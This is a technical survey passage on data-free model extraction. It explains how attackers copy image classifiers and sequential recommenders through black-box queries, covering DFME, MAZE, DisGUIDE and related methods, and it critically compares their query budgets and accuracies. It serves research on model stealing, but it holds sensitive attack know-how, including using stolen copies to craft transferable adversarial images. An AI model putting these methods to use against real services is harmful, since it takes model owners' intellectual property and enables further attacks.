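DFME uses a single direction per image (m = 1). The generator's step queries the victim on each of 256 images and on an altered copy of each, which makes 512 queries. The student's five steps take another 5 × 256 = 1,280. One round therefore takes 1,792 queries, 71% of which train the student directly, and a budget of 20 million allows about 11,160 rounds. Measuring the slope separately for every pixel value would take 3,073 queries per image, or about 787,000 for a single generator step.

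With m = 10, a round would use 4,096 queries, and only 31% of them would train the student. The extra directions give a better gradient, but Truong and colleagues found that the improvement did not justify the extra queries. Their CIFAR-10 student needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one or three directions, 16.3 million with five, 13.8 million with eight and 20 million with ten. The query count does not rise steadily with the number of directions, which suggests a fair amount of noise, but using one or three directions is clearly no worse than using more.

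Surprisingly, one direction is enough. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the true gradient. The cosine of the angle between them is typically below 0.02, where 1 would mean perfect alignment. But the estimate never points downhill, because the copier reverses the direction whenever the loss falls. When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign of the estimate at random half the time, the student never got past 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The generator can therefore learn from a very poor gradient as long as it points at least slightly uphill.

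Kariyappa and colleagues got a similar result when they gave their attack the victim's true gradient, which no outsider would have. The student's accuracy rose by only 3.8% on average at budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries, and the difference was negligible at 30 million. However, their attack needed more than one direction on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, ten directions worked better than one, five or twenty.

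### Why the loss matters

MAZE uses the KL divergence to measure disagreement, as most distillation does. Truong and colleagues argue that it is a poor choice here because its gradient fades as the student improves. Write Vᵢ and Sᵢ for the two models' probabilities for class i, and vᵢ and sᵢ for their logits. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to one of the student's logits is

∂KL/∂sᵢ = Sᵢ − Vᵢ.

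When the student's probability for a class is within 0.01 of the victim's, this slope is below 0.01 too. It approaches zero just as the generator needs a signal to find the remaining disagreements. DFME instead uses the L1 loss, the sum of the absolute differences between logits:

L1 = Σ |vᵢ − sᵢ|.

Its slope with respect to sᵢ is +1 or −1 however small the difference is, and vanishes only if the two logits are equal.

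Training the generator requires the loss gradient with respect to the image, which also depends on how each model's logits respond to the pixels. For a student close to the victim, Truong and colleagues show that the KL gradient is roughly Σ δᵢ(∂vᵢ/∂x − ∂sᵢ/∂x), where the weights δᵢ shrink to zero as the student approaches the victim. The L1 gradient sums the same differences with weights of +1 or −1. These differences may also shrink as the student approaches the victim, and Truong and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the result without further assumptions. When they measured both gradients during an attack, the KL gradient fell much faster.

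With everything else unchanged, switching from KL divergence to L1 loss raised the student's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.7% to 95.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Because the generator and student share one loss, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better queries and how much from better training on them.

The L1 loss needs logits, and most services return probabilities. Taking the logarithm of a probability gives the logit plus a constant, ln Vᵢ = vᵢ + C(x), where C is the same for every class but differs from image to image. DFME removes the constant by subtracting the average over the K classes:

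vᵢ* = ln Vᵢ − (1/K) Σⱼ ln Vⱼ.

For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303, which average −1.423. Subtracting this average gives recovered logits of 1.066, −0.186 and −0.880. These equal the true logits if the true logits average zero, and in the three victim architectures that Truong and colleagues checked, the average was within 0.00002 of zero. Without the subtraction, the student also has to learn an arbitrary constant for each image, and its CIFAR-10 accuracy drops to 73.2%. On SVHN, accuracy drops by less than one point. The method fails if the service rounds a small probability to zero, because zero has no logarithm.

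### How well the copies work

With 2 million queries, the DFME student reached 95.2% accuracy on SVHN, or 0.99 times the victim's 96.2%. With 20 million, it reached 88.1% on CIFAR-10, or 0.92 times the victim's 95.5%, and another 10 million queries raised this to 89.9%. The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing because a student trained on random inputs reached 84% on SVHN but only 10% on CIFAR-10.

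MAZE's published results are just as good, but less certain. MAZE uses batches of 128 images and ten directions, or 2,048 queries per round, with a total budget of 30 million queries. It also retrains the student on old queries and their recorded answers, without new queries. This replay keeps the student from forgetting earlier images and adds 7.3% to its accuracy on average. Kariyappa and colleagues report 89.85% on CIFAR-10, or 0.97 of their victim's accuracy. Truong and colleagues reached only 45.6% when they tried to reproduce the attack from the paper's description, and Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. The victims and budgets differed, and DFME's own KL version reached 76.7%, so the low figure probably reflects missing details more than a flaw in the idea. Later papers still often quote 45.6% as MAZE's result, which makes their own improvements look larger.

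The same experiments show when a generator is worth the extra queries. Kariyappa and colleagues also copied each victim by sending it each image in a public collection once. For the CIFAR-10 victim, they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 and reached 82.56% accuracy. MAZE scored about seven points higher but used 600 times as many queries. For a victim that reads German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images did slightly better than MAZE, with 89.86% against 88.31%. The generator clearly won only where the public images were a bad match for the victim's task. When handwritten digits were used to copy a clothing classifier, the student reached 47.26%, against 82.9% for MAZE. With 100 of the victim's training images to guide the generator, an extended version of MAZE reached at least 0.97 of the victim's accuracy on every task and needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

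All of these accuracies were measured on real images, which a data-free copier doesn't have. Without them, the copier can't tell whether it has stopped at a bad moment, and the student's accuracy can swing widely during an attack. In *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025) ran a leading later method against a CIFAR-10 victim and found that the student was 51.43% accurate after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. They attribute the swings to the generator, whose images change every time its weights do, so the kind of data the student trains on keeps changing.

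Their remedy is to keep a main generator that changes slowly. In each round the copier trains a temporary duplicate for a few steps, uses it to make queries, and then moves the main generator only part of the way towards the duplicate. This made accuracy steadier and up to 10.3 points higher than with the earlier method. Tuning presents the same difficulty. Truong and colleagues note that accuracy can be sensitive to settings such as learning rates, and that their query budgets don't count the queries used to find good ones.

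### When the victim returns only a label

Forward differences are of little use with hard labels. A tiny change to an image almost never changes the victim's top class, so the estimated slope is nearly always zero. The copier can instead compute gradients through the student, which they own, or through a second student.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, take the first route with a method called DFMS-HL. Its generator doesn't look for disagreement at all. One part of its loss is that of an ordinary GAN, which keeps the generated images close to a set of stand-in pictures. The other part rewards variety across classes. If αⱼ is the student's average probability for class j over a batch of images, the generator minimises

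Σ αⱼ ln αⱼ,

which is lowest when every class gets an equal share. Without this term, the generator made very few images of some classes, and a student that sees only hard labels then learns almost nothing about them. Adding it raised accuracy by about 6 points.

The stand-in images can be simple shapes, drawn without any real data. Sanyal and colleagues used 50,000 images of triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. With these and 8 million queries, the student reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.59%. An earlier hard-label method had used 4 billion queries to reach 50.18% against a slightly weaker victim. Replacing the shapes with photographs from 40 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to CIFAR-10 raised the student's accuracy to 92.06%. The shapes worked much less well on a harder task, copying a CIFAR-100 victim with 78.52% accuracy. There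 the student reached 43.56% with shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs.

A soft-label version of the method, which borrows DFME's L1 loss and logit recovery, reached 91.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the drawn shapes and 20 million queries. DFME scored three points lower with the same number. A generator that makes varied, vaguely picture-like images can evidently do at least as well as one trained to find images on which the two models disagree.

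*IDEAL* (Zhang, Chen and Lyu, 2022) trains the generator without querying the victim, so every query is used to train the student. In each round, the copier starts with a fresh generator and gives it random target classes. The generator trains for five steps to make images that the student confidently puts in those classes, with a second loss term that keeps the classes balanced. The copier then sends 250 of the images to the victim, once each, and trains the student on the hard labels that come back. When the victim's label differs from the student's, it corrects a confident mistake. Five steps is a compromise, since too few give poor images and too many give images that suit only the current student.

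With 250,000 queries, the IDEAL student reached 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 93.85%. Without a fresh generator each round, accuracy fell to 55.32%. IDEAL also copied a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, reaching over 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries, though classifying handwritten digits is about the easiest task available.

Zhang and colleagues also report that IDEAL beats DFME, reaching 63.77% accuracy with 200,000 queries against DFME's 57.94% with 10 million. This comparison is misleading because DFME's score appears to come from running it on hard labels, which its gradient estimate was not designed for. With soft labels, DFME reaches 85% at about 10 million queries. IDEAL needs far fewer queries, but its student is far less accurate than the one DFME trains with soft labels at full budget.

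### Starting from a generator that already knows pictures

An untrained generator produces noise at first. Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, call this the cold-start problem: an attack wastes thousands of queries before its images become informative, and the victim's owner can easily notice the burst of noise. They replace the generator with Stable Diffusion, a public model trained on an enormous collection of real pictures to make realistic ones. They keep its weights fixed and search for input codes whose images make the victim uncertain, then query the victim with a cluster of small variations around each one.

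With 2,000 queries, the student agreed with an SVHN victim on 52.1% of test images, a reported lead of more than 16% over the best GAN-based attacks. This is an improvement for so few queries, but the student is still far from a usable copy. The search maximises the entropy of the victim's probabilities, yet the experiments assume a victim that returns only its top class. A single class has no entropy to maximise, so it is unclear what guided the search.

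Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, use Stable Diffusion more directly. They prompt it with the victim's class names, as in "a photo of a [class]", generate 200,000 images per task, and shrink them to the victim's input size. The copier first trains the student on these images, using the class named in each prompt as the label. The copier then sends some of the images to the victim, once each, and trains the student further on the answers.

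The CIFAR-10 student was already 80.6% accurate before any query. With 200,000 hard-label queries it reached 87.86%, against about 93.9% for the victim. Shi and colleagues give 87% for 5,000 queries in one passage, but their tables show 81.5% to 81.8%, and they report 84.22% for 10,000 queries. The lower figure for 5,000 queries is almost certainly the right one for hard labels. With soft labels, 5,000 queries gave 88.8%, more than 200,000 queries with hard labels.

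### What came from the victim

Any attack that starts from pre-trained parts needs a zero-query baseline, which is the student's performance before it receives any answers from the victim. Without one, there is no way to tell how much of the student's final performance came from the victim. For example, one student reached 81.5% accuracy after 5,000 queries, but its accuracy was already 80.6% before the first query, so the victim's answers added about one point.

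For DFME the baseline hardly matters. Its student starts with random weights and would score about 10% on ten classes, so nearly all of its 88.1% depends on the victim's answers. The baseline matters more for the diffusion student, which was already within 13.3 points of the victim before using any of its answers. Five thousand hard labels closed about 7% of that gap, 200,000 closed just over half, and 5,000 soft labels closed about 60%. The soft-label attack therefore copies the victim efficiently, but the hard-label student's accuracy at the same budget comes mostly from Stable Diffusion's ability to generate images of the classes.

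The comparison with older attacks has the same problem. Shi and colleagues found that DFME, MAZE and similar methods scored between 10% and 13% at 5,000 queries. That budget covers fewer than three rounds of DFME, and none of those students had been trained beforehand. A student trained on the diffusion images without querying the victim would have beaten them by almost 70 points.

The same goes for agreement, because at these accuracies the unqueried student and the victim must already agree on at least 74.5% of the test images. A stricter control would also give the unqueried student the same amount of extra training, using the prompt labels instead of the victim's answers, since some of the improvement may come from training for longer. Shi and colleagues did run the opposite test, in which a student skipped the first stage and learned only from the 5,000 queries. It reached 47.9%, so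 the victim's answers were informative on their own but mostly repeated what a student would already have learned from the prompt labels.

Whether such attacks are data-free depends on the definition. According to a review by Oliynyk and colleagues, some papers use the term to mean that the attack involves no real data at any stage, while others mean only that the student never trains on real data. Oliynyk and colleagues use the looser definition, so they group methods that start from noise with methods that start from Stable Diffusion.

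### Queries per training image

The table compares the main results on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images. The fourth column shows the number of queries divided by 50,000.

| Attack | Victim's answers | Queries | Queries per training image | Student's accuracy | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE (Kariyappa and colleagues) | Soft labels | 30 million | 600 | 89.85% | 92.26% |
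| DFME (Truong and colleagues) | Soft labels | 20 million | 400 | 88.1% | 95.5% |
| DFMS-HL with drawn shapes (Sanyal and colleagues) | Hard labels | 8 million | 160 | 84.51% | 95.59% |
| IDEAL (Zhang and colleagues) | Hard labels | 250,000 | 5 | 68.82% | 93.85% |
| Diffusion images (Shi and colleagues) | Hard labels | 200,000 | 4 | 87.86% | 93.9% |
| Diffusion images (Shi and colleagues) | Hard labels | none | 0 | 80.6% | 93.9% |

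Oliynyk and colleagues made the same calculation for the image attacks in their review. Data-free attacks that use millions of queries make at least 100 for every image in the victim's training set, while most attacks with real images make between 0.01 and 1. DFME's attack on SVHN is an exception, with about 27 queries for each of some 73,000 training images, because the task is easy.

At Google's 2016 price of 50 cents per thousand queries, DFME's 20 million queries would cost $10,000. The victim model was trained on 50,000 thumbnail images, and paying people to label that many would often cost less. The attack makes economic sense mainly when the images are unavailable, as with medical scans or industrial photographs, or when the copier has the victim model on a device and can query it for free.

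## Using disagreement between students to pick queries

DFME uses 29% of its queries to find out which images the student gets wrong. A copier can avoid these queries by training two students on the same answers and comparing them. If they disagree about an image, at least one of them must disagree with the victim. The copier owns both students, so the comparison takes computing time but no queries.

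### A lower bound on the students' error

With hard labels the principle is obvious. If one student answers "cat" and the other "fox", the victim's answer can match only one of them. For soft labels, Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, derive it from the triangle inequality. For students S₁ and S₂ and victim V,

‖S₁(x) − S₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖S₁(x) − V(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − V(x)‖.

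This holds because S₁ − S₂ equals (S₁ − V) + (V − S₂), and the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes.

Suppose the students' probabilities for cat, fox and dog are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The L1 distance between them is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8, so the students' distances from the victim add up to at least 0.8, and at least one student is 0.4 or more away from it. If the victim's probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), both students are 0.4 away. If the victim's probabilities match the first student's, the second student is 0.8 away.

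A generator can drive the two students apart without moving either of them away from the victim, although Beetham and colleagues conclude that at least one must be moving away. The inequality sets only a minimum for the students' combined error. Suppose both students answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for one image and the victim answers (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The students' disagreement is 0, but each is 1.2 away from the victim, so their combined error is 2.4. If the generator moves from this image to the earlier one, where the victim answered (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the disagreement rises to 0.8 while the combined error falls to 0.8.

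### Query by committee

The idea is much older than data-free extraction. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a group of students on the same examples, then querying an input that half of them classify one way and half the other. The goal is to halve the version space, the set of all possible students that fit every answer so far. If an input splits this set in half, either answer rules out half of it and so gives one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. Nobody can compute the whole version space for most models, so the committee serves as a small sample from it.

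The simplest example is guessing a hidden number between 0 and 1, where each answer reveals whether the guess was too high or too low. After ten random guesses, the interval that could still contain the number is 1/6 wide on average. Ten guesses, each at the midpoint of the remaining interval, shrink it to 1/1024, which would take about 2,000 random guesses. A committee of two picks two numbers at random from the remaining interval and guesses somewhere between them. This is less efficient than guessing the midpoint, but the error still falls exponentially. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that a two-member committee's error falls exponentially whenever the information gained per query stays above some fixed positive amount.

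The theory assumes that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, and that the committee is a random sample from the version space. Neither assumption is likely to hold when a neural network copies an unknown victim. The committee may also help only after many queries. When Seung and colleagues simulated one perceptron (a single artificial neuron) learning from another, a committee of two did hardly better than random inputs until the queries outnumbered the weights. A standard image network has over ten million weights. If the same holds for such networks, an attack with 30,000 queries would end long before the committee became useful.

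Seung and colleagues found their queries by screening random inputs. They noted that this search takes longer as the students improve, because inputs they disagree on become rare. A generator trained to produce such inputs avoids the search.

### Dual Student Networks

Beetham and colleagues kept most of DFME's design, including its generator, but added a second student. In each round, the copier first adjusts the generator to increase the L1 distance between the students' answers. The copier then sends five new batches of images to the victim and trains both students on the victim's answers. The generator's gradient runs through the two students, so the copier can calculate it exactly. Each round uses five-sevenths as many queries as a round of DFME, and the method also works with hard labels.

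With 20 million soft-label queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, the students reached 91.34% accuracy, compared with 88.10% for DFME. With hard labels, they reached 78.72%, compared with 68.40% for an adapted version of DFME. They needed 6.43 million soft-label queries to reach 85% accuracy, while DFME needed 11.56 million. Removing the generator's queries would cut DFME's total to about 8.3 million. The rest of the reduction presumably comes from better images and from averaging the two students' outputs at test time.

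On CIFAR-100, where the victim was 77.99% accurate, the method reached 45.32% accuracy with soft labels and 9.77% with hard labels. Beetham and colleagues blame the generator, which made far more images of some classes than others because its loss didn't reward an even spread.

They also used the method to improve a student already trained with DFMS-HL, the attack that keeps generated images close to drawn shapes and spreads them across classes. They paired this student with a new one and a new generator, and used another million queries. The original student's hard-label accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.61% to 85.06%. They tested only that student, so averaging two students cannot explain the gain. They did not compare this with running DFMS-HL for longer, so the extra queries might explain part of the gain.

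### DisGUIDE

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) combines the two-student idea with a reward for class variety and the replay of old queries. The students have the same architecture and train on the same images, so their differences come almost entirely from their different random starting weights.

1. The copier generates 256 images and runs both students on them, then adjusts the generator to increase disagreement and spread the answers more evenly over the classes. This step uses no queries.
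2. The copier generates 256 new images, sends them to the victim and trains both students on its answers with the cross-entropy loss.
3. The copier adds these images and answers to a store of up to one million, draws three batches from the store at random, and trains both students on them.

Every query therefore goes directly into training the students. A budget of 20 million allows about 78,000 rounds, compared with about 11,000 for DFME.

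The generator minimises L_D + λL_div. The first part is the disagreement loss,

L_D = −(1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ std(A₁ᵢₖ, A₂ᵢₖ),

where N is the number of images, K is the number of classes, and A₁ᵢₖ and A₂ᵢₖ are the probabilities that the two students give image i for class k. The standard deviation of two numbers is proportional to the gap between them, so minimising L_D amounts to maximising the L1 distance between the students. In the example with cat, fox and dog, the first two classes contribute equally and dog contributes nothing.

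The second part, L_div, is the class-diversity loss from DFMS-HL, with each class's share averaged over both students. It discourages the generator from repeatedly making one kind of image that the students disagree on. The weight λ was 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 0.04 for CIFAR-100.

The table shows the accuracy of the two students combined, by adding their probabilities, and the average accuracy of one student alone.

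| Victim's task | Victim's answers | Queries | Victim | Two students combined | One student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft labels | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% | 87.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft labels | 10 million | 77.52% | 69.47% | 68.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard labels | 10 million | 77.70% | 62.04% | 60.55% |

DisGUIDE needed 3.13 million queries to pass the CIFAR-10 accuracy that DFME reached with 20 million. Its largest lead was on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, where DFMS-HL had reached 43.56%. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, it led by 3.4 points, but this lead is less certain because the 95% confidence interval for DisGUIDE's result was ±1.7 points. Combining the students added at most 1.5 points, so most of DisGUIDE's advantage comes from how it trains each one.

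### What the disagreement loss adds

None of DisGUIDE's reported experiments removes the disagreement loss. Rosenthal and colleagues found that changing the size of the replay store made little difference, but replaying five batches per round instead of one raised soft-label accuracy from 92.3% to 93.7% at 8 million queries. Turning one-eighth of the images grey added 2.4 points with hard labels and almost nothing with soft ones. DisGUIDE's lead over DFME could therefore come from disagreement, class diversity, replay, a different student loss or a mix of these.

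Rewarding class diversity alone works well. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, used one student and trained the generator only to spread that student's answers across classes. With 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 victim of 93.0% accuracy, their student reached 88.5%, or 0.95 of the victim's accuracy, while DFME reached 86.9% against the same victim. Dual Student Networks, which rewards disagreement but not diversity, reached 0.96 of its victim's accuracy, and DisGUIDE, which rewards both and adds replay, reached 0.98. Neither reward looks clearly better than the other, though the comparison is rough because the victims and training details differ.

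Diversity doesn't fully explain a student's success either. Liu, Wen and colleagues found that the victim's answers to DFME's images were spread comparatively unevenly over the classes, even though DFME's student did well. They concede that difficult images can also produce a good copy.

*CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a later attack from DisGUIDE's group, provides a more direct test. It replaces the single generator with eight, keeps the replayed images balanced across classes, and adds a selection step in which the copier makes 1,000 images but sends the victim only 250, choosing those with the most disagreement within each class. Across 17 victims, adding this step raised accuracy for eight and lowered it for nine, though the researchers found that it made results steadier. Selecting for disagreement seems to add little when the generators are already trained to produce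 it.

In the same experiments, these methods did badly on small budgets. With 250,000 hard-label queries, DisGUIDE's students reached 18.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CaBaGE's reached 26.03%, compared with 93.85% for the victim and 10% for guessing. Rosenthal and colleagues also re-ran IDEAL, whose published result for this budget was 68.82%. They found that its code sends the victim up to 162 randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each image but counts them as one query, so the published result used far more than 250,000 queries. Without the extra versions, IDEAL reached 20.40%.

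### Five students and a public pool

Disagreement can also guide the choice of real images. The attack in *Army of Thieves* trains five students with different architectures, all pre-trained on ImageNet, and uses ImageNet as the query pool. The victim returns hard labels, and the budget is 30,000 queries. The copier sets aside 3,000 of these for validation and uses the rest in ten cycles of 2,700. It picks images at random in the first cycle, then ranks the remaining images by one of two scores in later cycles.

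Consensus entropy is the entropy of the students' average probabilities. It is high when the students disagree, but also when all five are unsure in the same way. Label disagreement is the entropy of the students' votes, where each student votes for its top class. If four students answer "ship" and one answers "truck", the vote shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. Five different answers give 1.61, and a unanimous vote gives 0. Five votes can split in only seven ways, so this score sorts more than a million images into seven groups.

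At the end, the five students vote. On CIFAR-10, where the victim was 92.18% accurate, the group reached between 81.9% and 83.1%, depending on the score and on whether the copier added pseudo-labels. A single student trained on random images reached 75.64%, and one that chose images by its own entropy reached 74.21%. The group also benefits from voting and stronger architectures, so the difference can't be attributed to choosing by disagreement alone.

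One of the five students is a ResNet-34, the same architecture as the victim and the single students used for comparison, so its individual accuracy gives a fairer idea of what the choice of images contributes. In the table, CUBS-200 is a set of bird species. The group figures are the better of the two scores, without pseudo-labels.

| Victim's task | Random images, one student | Own entropy, one student | Group's images, ResNet-34 alone | Group's images, EfficientNet-B2 alone | Group vote |
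|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.64% | 74.21% | 74.21% | 87.61% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.0% | 40.59% | 43.77% | 50.33% | 48.62% |
| Caltech-256 | 59.01% | 54.14% | 59.37% | 65.75% | 64.75% |
| CUBS-200 | 33.78% | 29.43% | 36.29% | 36.33% | 38.83% |

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-34 did slightly worse with the group's images than a single student did with random ones. On the other three tasks it did better by 0.4 to 2.5 points, which may overstate the gain because the individual figures are each student's best result. On the same three tasks, the group's images gave results 3 to 7 points better than images a single student chose using its own entropy. Using a group therefore mostly avoided the harm done by a poor selection rule and gained little over random choice.

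The rest of the group's lead comes from the vote and the other architectures. EfficientNet-B2, the student that did best on ImageNet beforehand, beat the vote on three of the four tasks. *Army of Thieves* doesn't report how five students vote after training on random images, a comparison that would show how much the selection adds to the group's score.

*Army of Thieves* also tests adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. On CIFAR-10, images designed to fool the ResNet-34 student also fooled the victim 97.64% of the time, compared with 54.81% for images designed to fool EfficientNet-B2. Yet EfficientNet-B2 was the most accurate student, agreeing with the victim on 87.12% of ordinary test images, compared with 75.33% for ResNet-34. Someone copying a model to attack it may be better off with a less accurate student that resembles the victim internally.

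### Errors that the students share

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that all the students make. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, extended query by committee to groups of neural networks, and their work shows how much of the error disagreement captures. Let f₁, …, f_M be the students' outputs for one class, f̄ their average and v the victim's output. As *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) sets out,

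(f̄ − v)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − v)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The left side is the squared error of the averaged output. It equals the students' average squared error minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call ambiguity. The copier can calculate the ambiguity without querying the victim, because v doesn't appear in it.

If the victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and two students give 0.6 and 0.8, the students' average squared error is 0.05. Their ambiguity, the average squared distance from their mean of 0.7, is 0.01, and the squared error of that mean is 0.04. Disagreement therefore accounts for only a fifth of the error. If both students moved to 0.7, they would agree but still be wrong by 0.2. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) also notes that independently trained models can agree closely even if both have high error.

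Students trained on the same answers are likely to share mistakes, especially on kinds of image that no query has covered. DisGUIDE's two students also share an architecture, and the five in *Army of Thieves* were all pretrained on ImageNet. Both groups differ greatly from the 1992 committee, whose members were drawn at random from all the models consistent with the answers.

Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledged in the DisGUIDE paper that the students could settle on the same wrong answers, leaving no disagreement to train the generator. They had not seen this happen, and suggested restarting with different random weights if it did. It probably happened in their later experiments. Against a small digit classifier trained on MNIST, with 25,000 queries, DisGUIDE scored 11.35% in all nine runs. Of MNIST's 10,000 test images, 1,135 are 1s, so a student that always answers "1" would get this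 score. The identical results across nine runs suggest that restarting would not have helped. Balancing the replayed images across classes raised the average score to 48.58%.

Pseudo-labels can reinforce errors that the students share, just as they can reinforce a single student's errors. In *Army of Thieves*, once the queries run out, the copier takes images on which all five students agree with at least 90% confidence and trains on their shared answer. This raised the group's accuracy by up to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on CIFAR-100, but lowered it by about 2 points on Caltech-256. *Army of Thieves* attributes the drop to class imbalance, since the students are confident about some classes much more often than others.

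The copier has to query some images on which the students agree to detect errors they share. If the victim's label differs from theirs on 25 of 500 such images chosen at random, the students are wrong on about 5% of the images they agree on. DFME's generator can search for these errors directly, but every step of the search requires queries.

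## Learning from ranked lists

A top-k list from a recommender or search engine contains no scores, but its order still carries a lot of information. A sequential recommender scores every item in the catalogue for how likely it is to follow the items someone has recently viewed or bought, then lists the highest-scoring ones. If it lists 100 of the 13,046 games in a dataset from the online shop Steam, the copier learns the order of all 4,950 pairs of listed games, and that every listed game outranks the 12,946 unlisted ones. Such a list can carry up to about 1,370 bits, while the top game alone carries at most 14.

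The list doesn't show how far apart the scores are. Scores of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 produce the same order as 5.0, 1.1 and 1.0, although the middle game is nearly tied for first in one case and for last in the other. The list also doesn't rank games below the cut-off, so a game that just missed it looks the same as the least suitable game in the shop.

### A loss that needs only the order

Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, trained students on such lists with a pairwise loss, which compares two items at a time. Write s₁, …, s_k for the student's scores for the k listed items, in the victim's order, and n₁, …, n_k for its scores for k items drawn at random from the catalogue. The loss is

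L = (1/(k−1)) Σ max(0, sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ + λ₁) + (1/k) Σ max(0, nᵢ − sᵢ + λ₂).

Both sums use a hinge, a penalty that falls to zero once the item that should rank higher outscores the other by a set margin. The first sum keeps neighbouring items in the victim's order, with a margin of λ₁. The second keeps each listed item above one randomly drawn item, with a margin of λ₂.

Suppose the victim lists three items and the student scores them 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0. The drawn items score 1.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The margin is 0.5 between neighboring listed items and 1.0 between listed and drawn items, the values Yue and colleagues used for Steam. The student scores the top two items in the wrong order, so the penalty for that pair is 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.8. The next pair has no penalty because 2.3 exceeds 1.0 by more than 0.5. The average over the two pairs is 0.4. Against the drawn items, the penalties are 1.8 − 2.0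 + 1.0 = 0.8, then 0, then 0.2 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 0.2, which average 0.333. The total loss is about 0.733, and training lowers it mainly by raising the first item's score.

Comparing only neighbouring items takes little compute and is enough in principle, because a list is fully in order if every neighbouring pair is. But the margin requires gaps between the copy's scores that may not exist between the victim's. With 100 items and a margin of 0.5, the loss reaches zero only if the copy scores the top item at least 49.5 above the last, however close together the victim's scores are.

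The loss also misses some errors when it compares listed items with drawn ones. In the example, a drawn item scores 1.8 and the third listed item scores 1.0, which is clearly the wrong order, but the loss compares the third item only with the drawn item at 0.2. Random draws also seldom include the items just below the cut-off. If the copier draws 100 of some 13,000 games for each list, the game that just missed the list is drawn for only about one list in 130.

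### Feeding the recommender its own suggestions

The copier also needs sequences to send. It can't use another shop's data, because the victim accepts only items from its own catalogue. Random sequences don't resemble real customers' behaviour, so Yue and colleagues build sequences autoregressively, taking each new item from the victim's output for the sequence so far.

1. The copier picks a random first item and sends it to the victim.
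2. The copier chooses one of the 100 items that come back at random and adds it to the sequence.
3. The copier sends the longer sequence and returns to step 2, stopping at 200 items for films or 50 for games and beauty products.

Every list the model returns along a sequence becomes a training example. Yue and colleagues count each sequence as one unit of the query budget, so their budget of 5,000 yields about 250,000 lists for games or beauty products and about a million for films. That budget is small only when counted in sequences, since the film dataset, MovieLens-1M, contains only about a million ratings.

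Top-10 agreement is the share of the victim's ten highest-ranked items that are also among the student's ten, in any order. When students shared the victim's architecture and trained on 5,000 sequences, agreement averaged 0.574 for autoregressive sequences and 0.452 for random ones. In a test that hides a customer's real next item among 100 random ones, the students ranked it in their top ten about 94.5% as often as the victims did. But this test is a poor guide to how closely a student copies its victim. On Steam, one student trained on random sequences scored 0.849 and its victim 0.848, but their top-10 agreement was only 0.642.

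In *Sim4Rec*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that autoregressive sequences contain too many popular items and too many repeats. They make the copier favour items it has rarely used and halve the chance of picking an item already in the sequence. They then train a generator on these sequences and reward it for new ones on which the student's and victim's outputs differ. Generators in image attacks work similarly, but items, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, so Sim4Rec trains its generator by reinforcement learning.

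The table shows top-10 agreement when the student has the victim's architecture. NARM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, while SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers. The 1,000-sequence figures come from Wang, Su and colleagues and the 5,000-sequence figures from Yue and colleagues, who trained their own victims.

| Dataset | Architecture | Random, 1,000 | Autoregressive, 1,000 | Sim4Rec, 1,000 | Random, 5,000 | Autoregressive, 5,000 |
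|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | NARM | 0.568 | 0.689 | 0.710 | 0.605 | 0.747 |
| MovieLens-1M | SASRec | 0.332 | 0.502 | 0.723 | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| MovieLens-1M | BERT4Rec | – | – | – | 0.488 | 0.593 |
| Steam | NARM | 0.587 | 0.611 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| Steam | SASRec | 0.206 | 0.502 | 0.645 | 0.556 | 0.702 |
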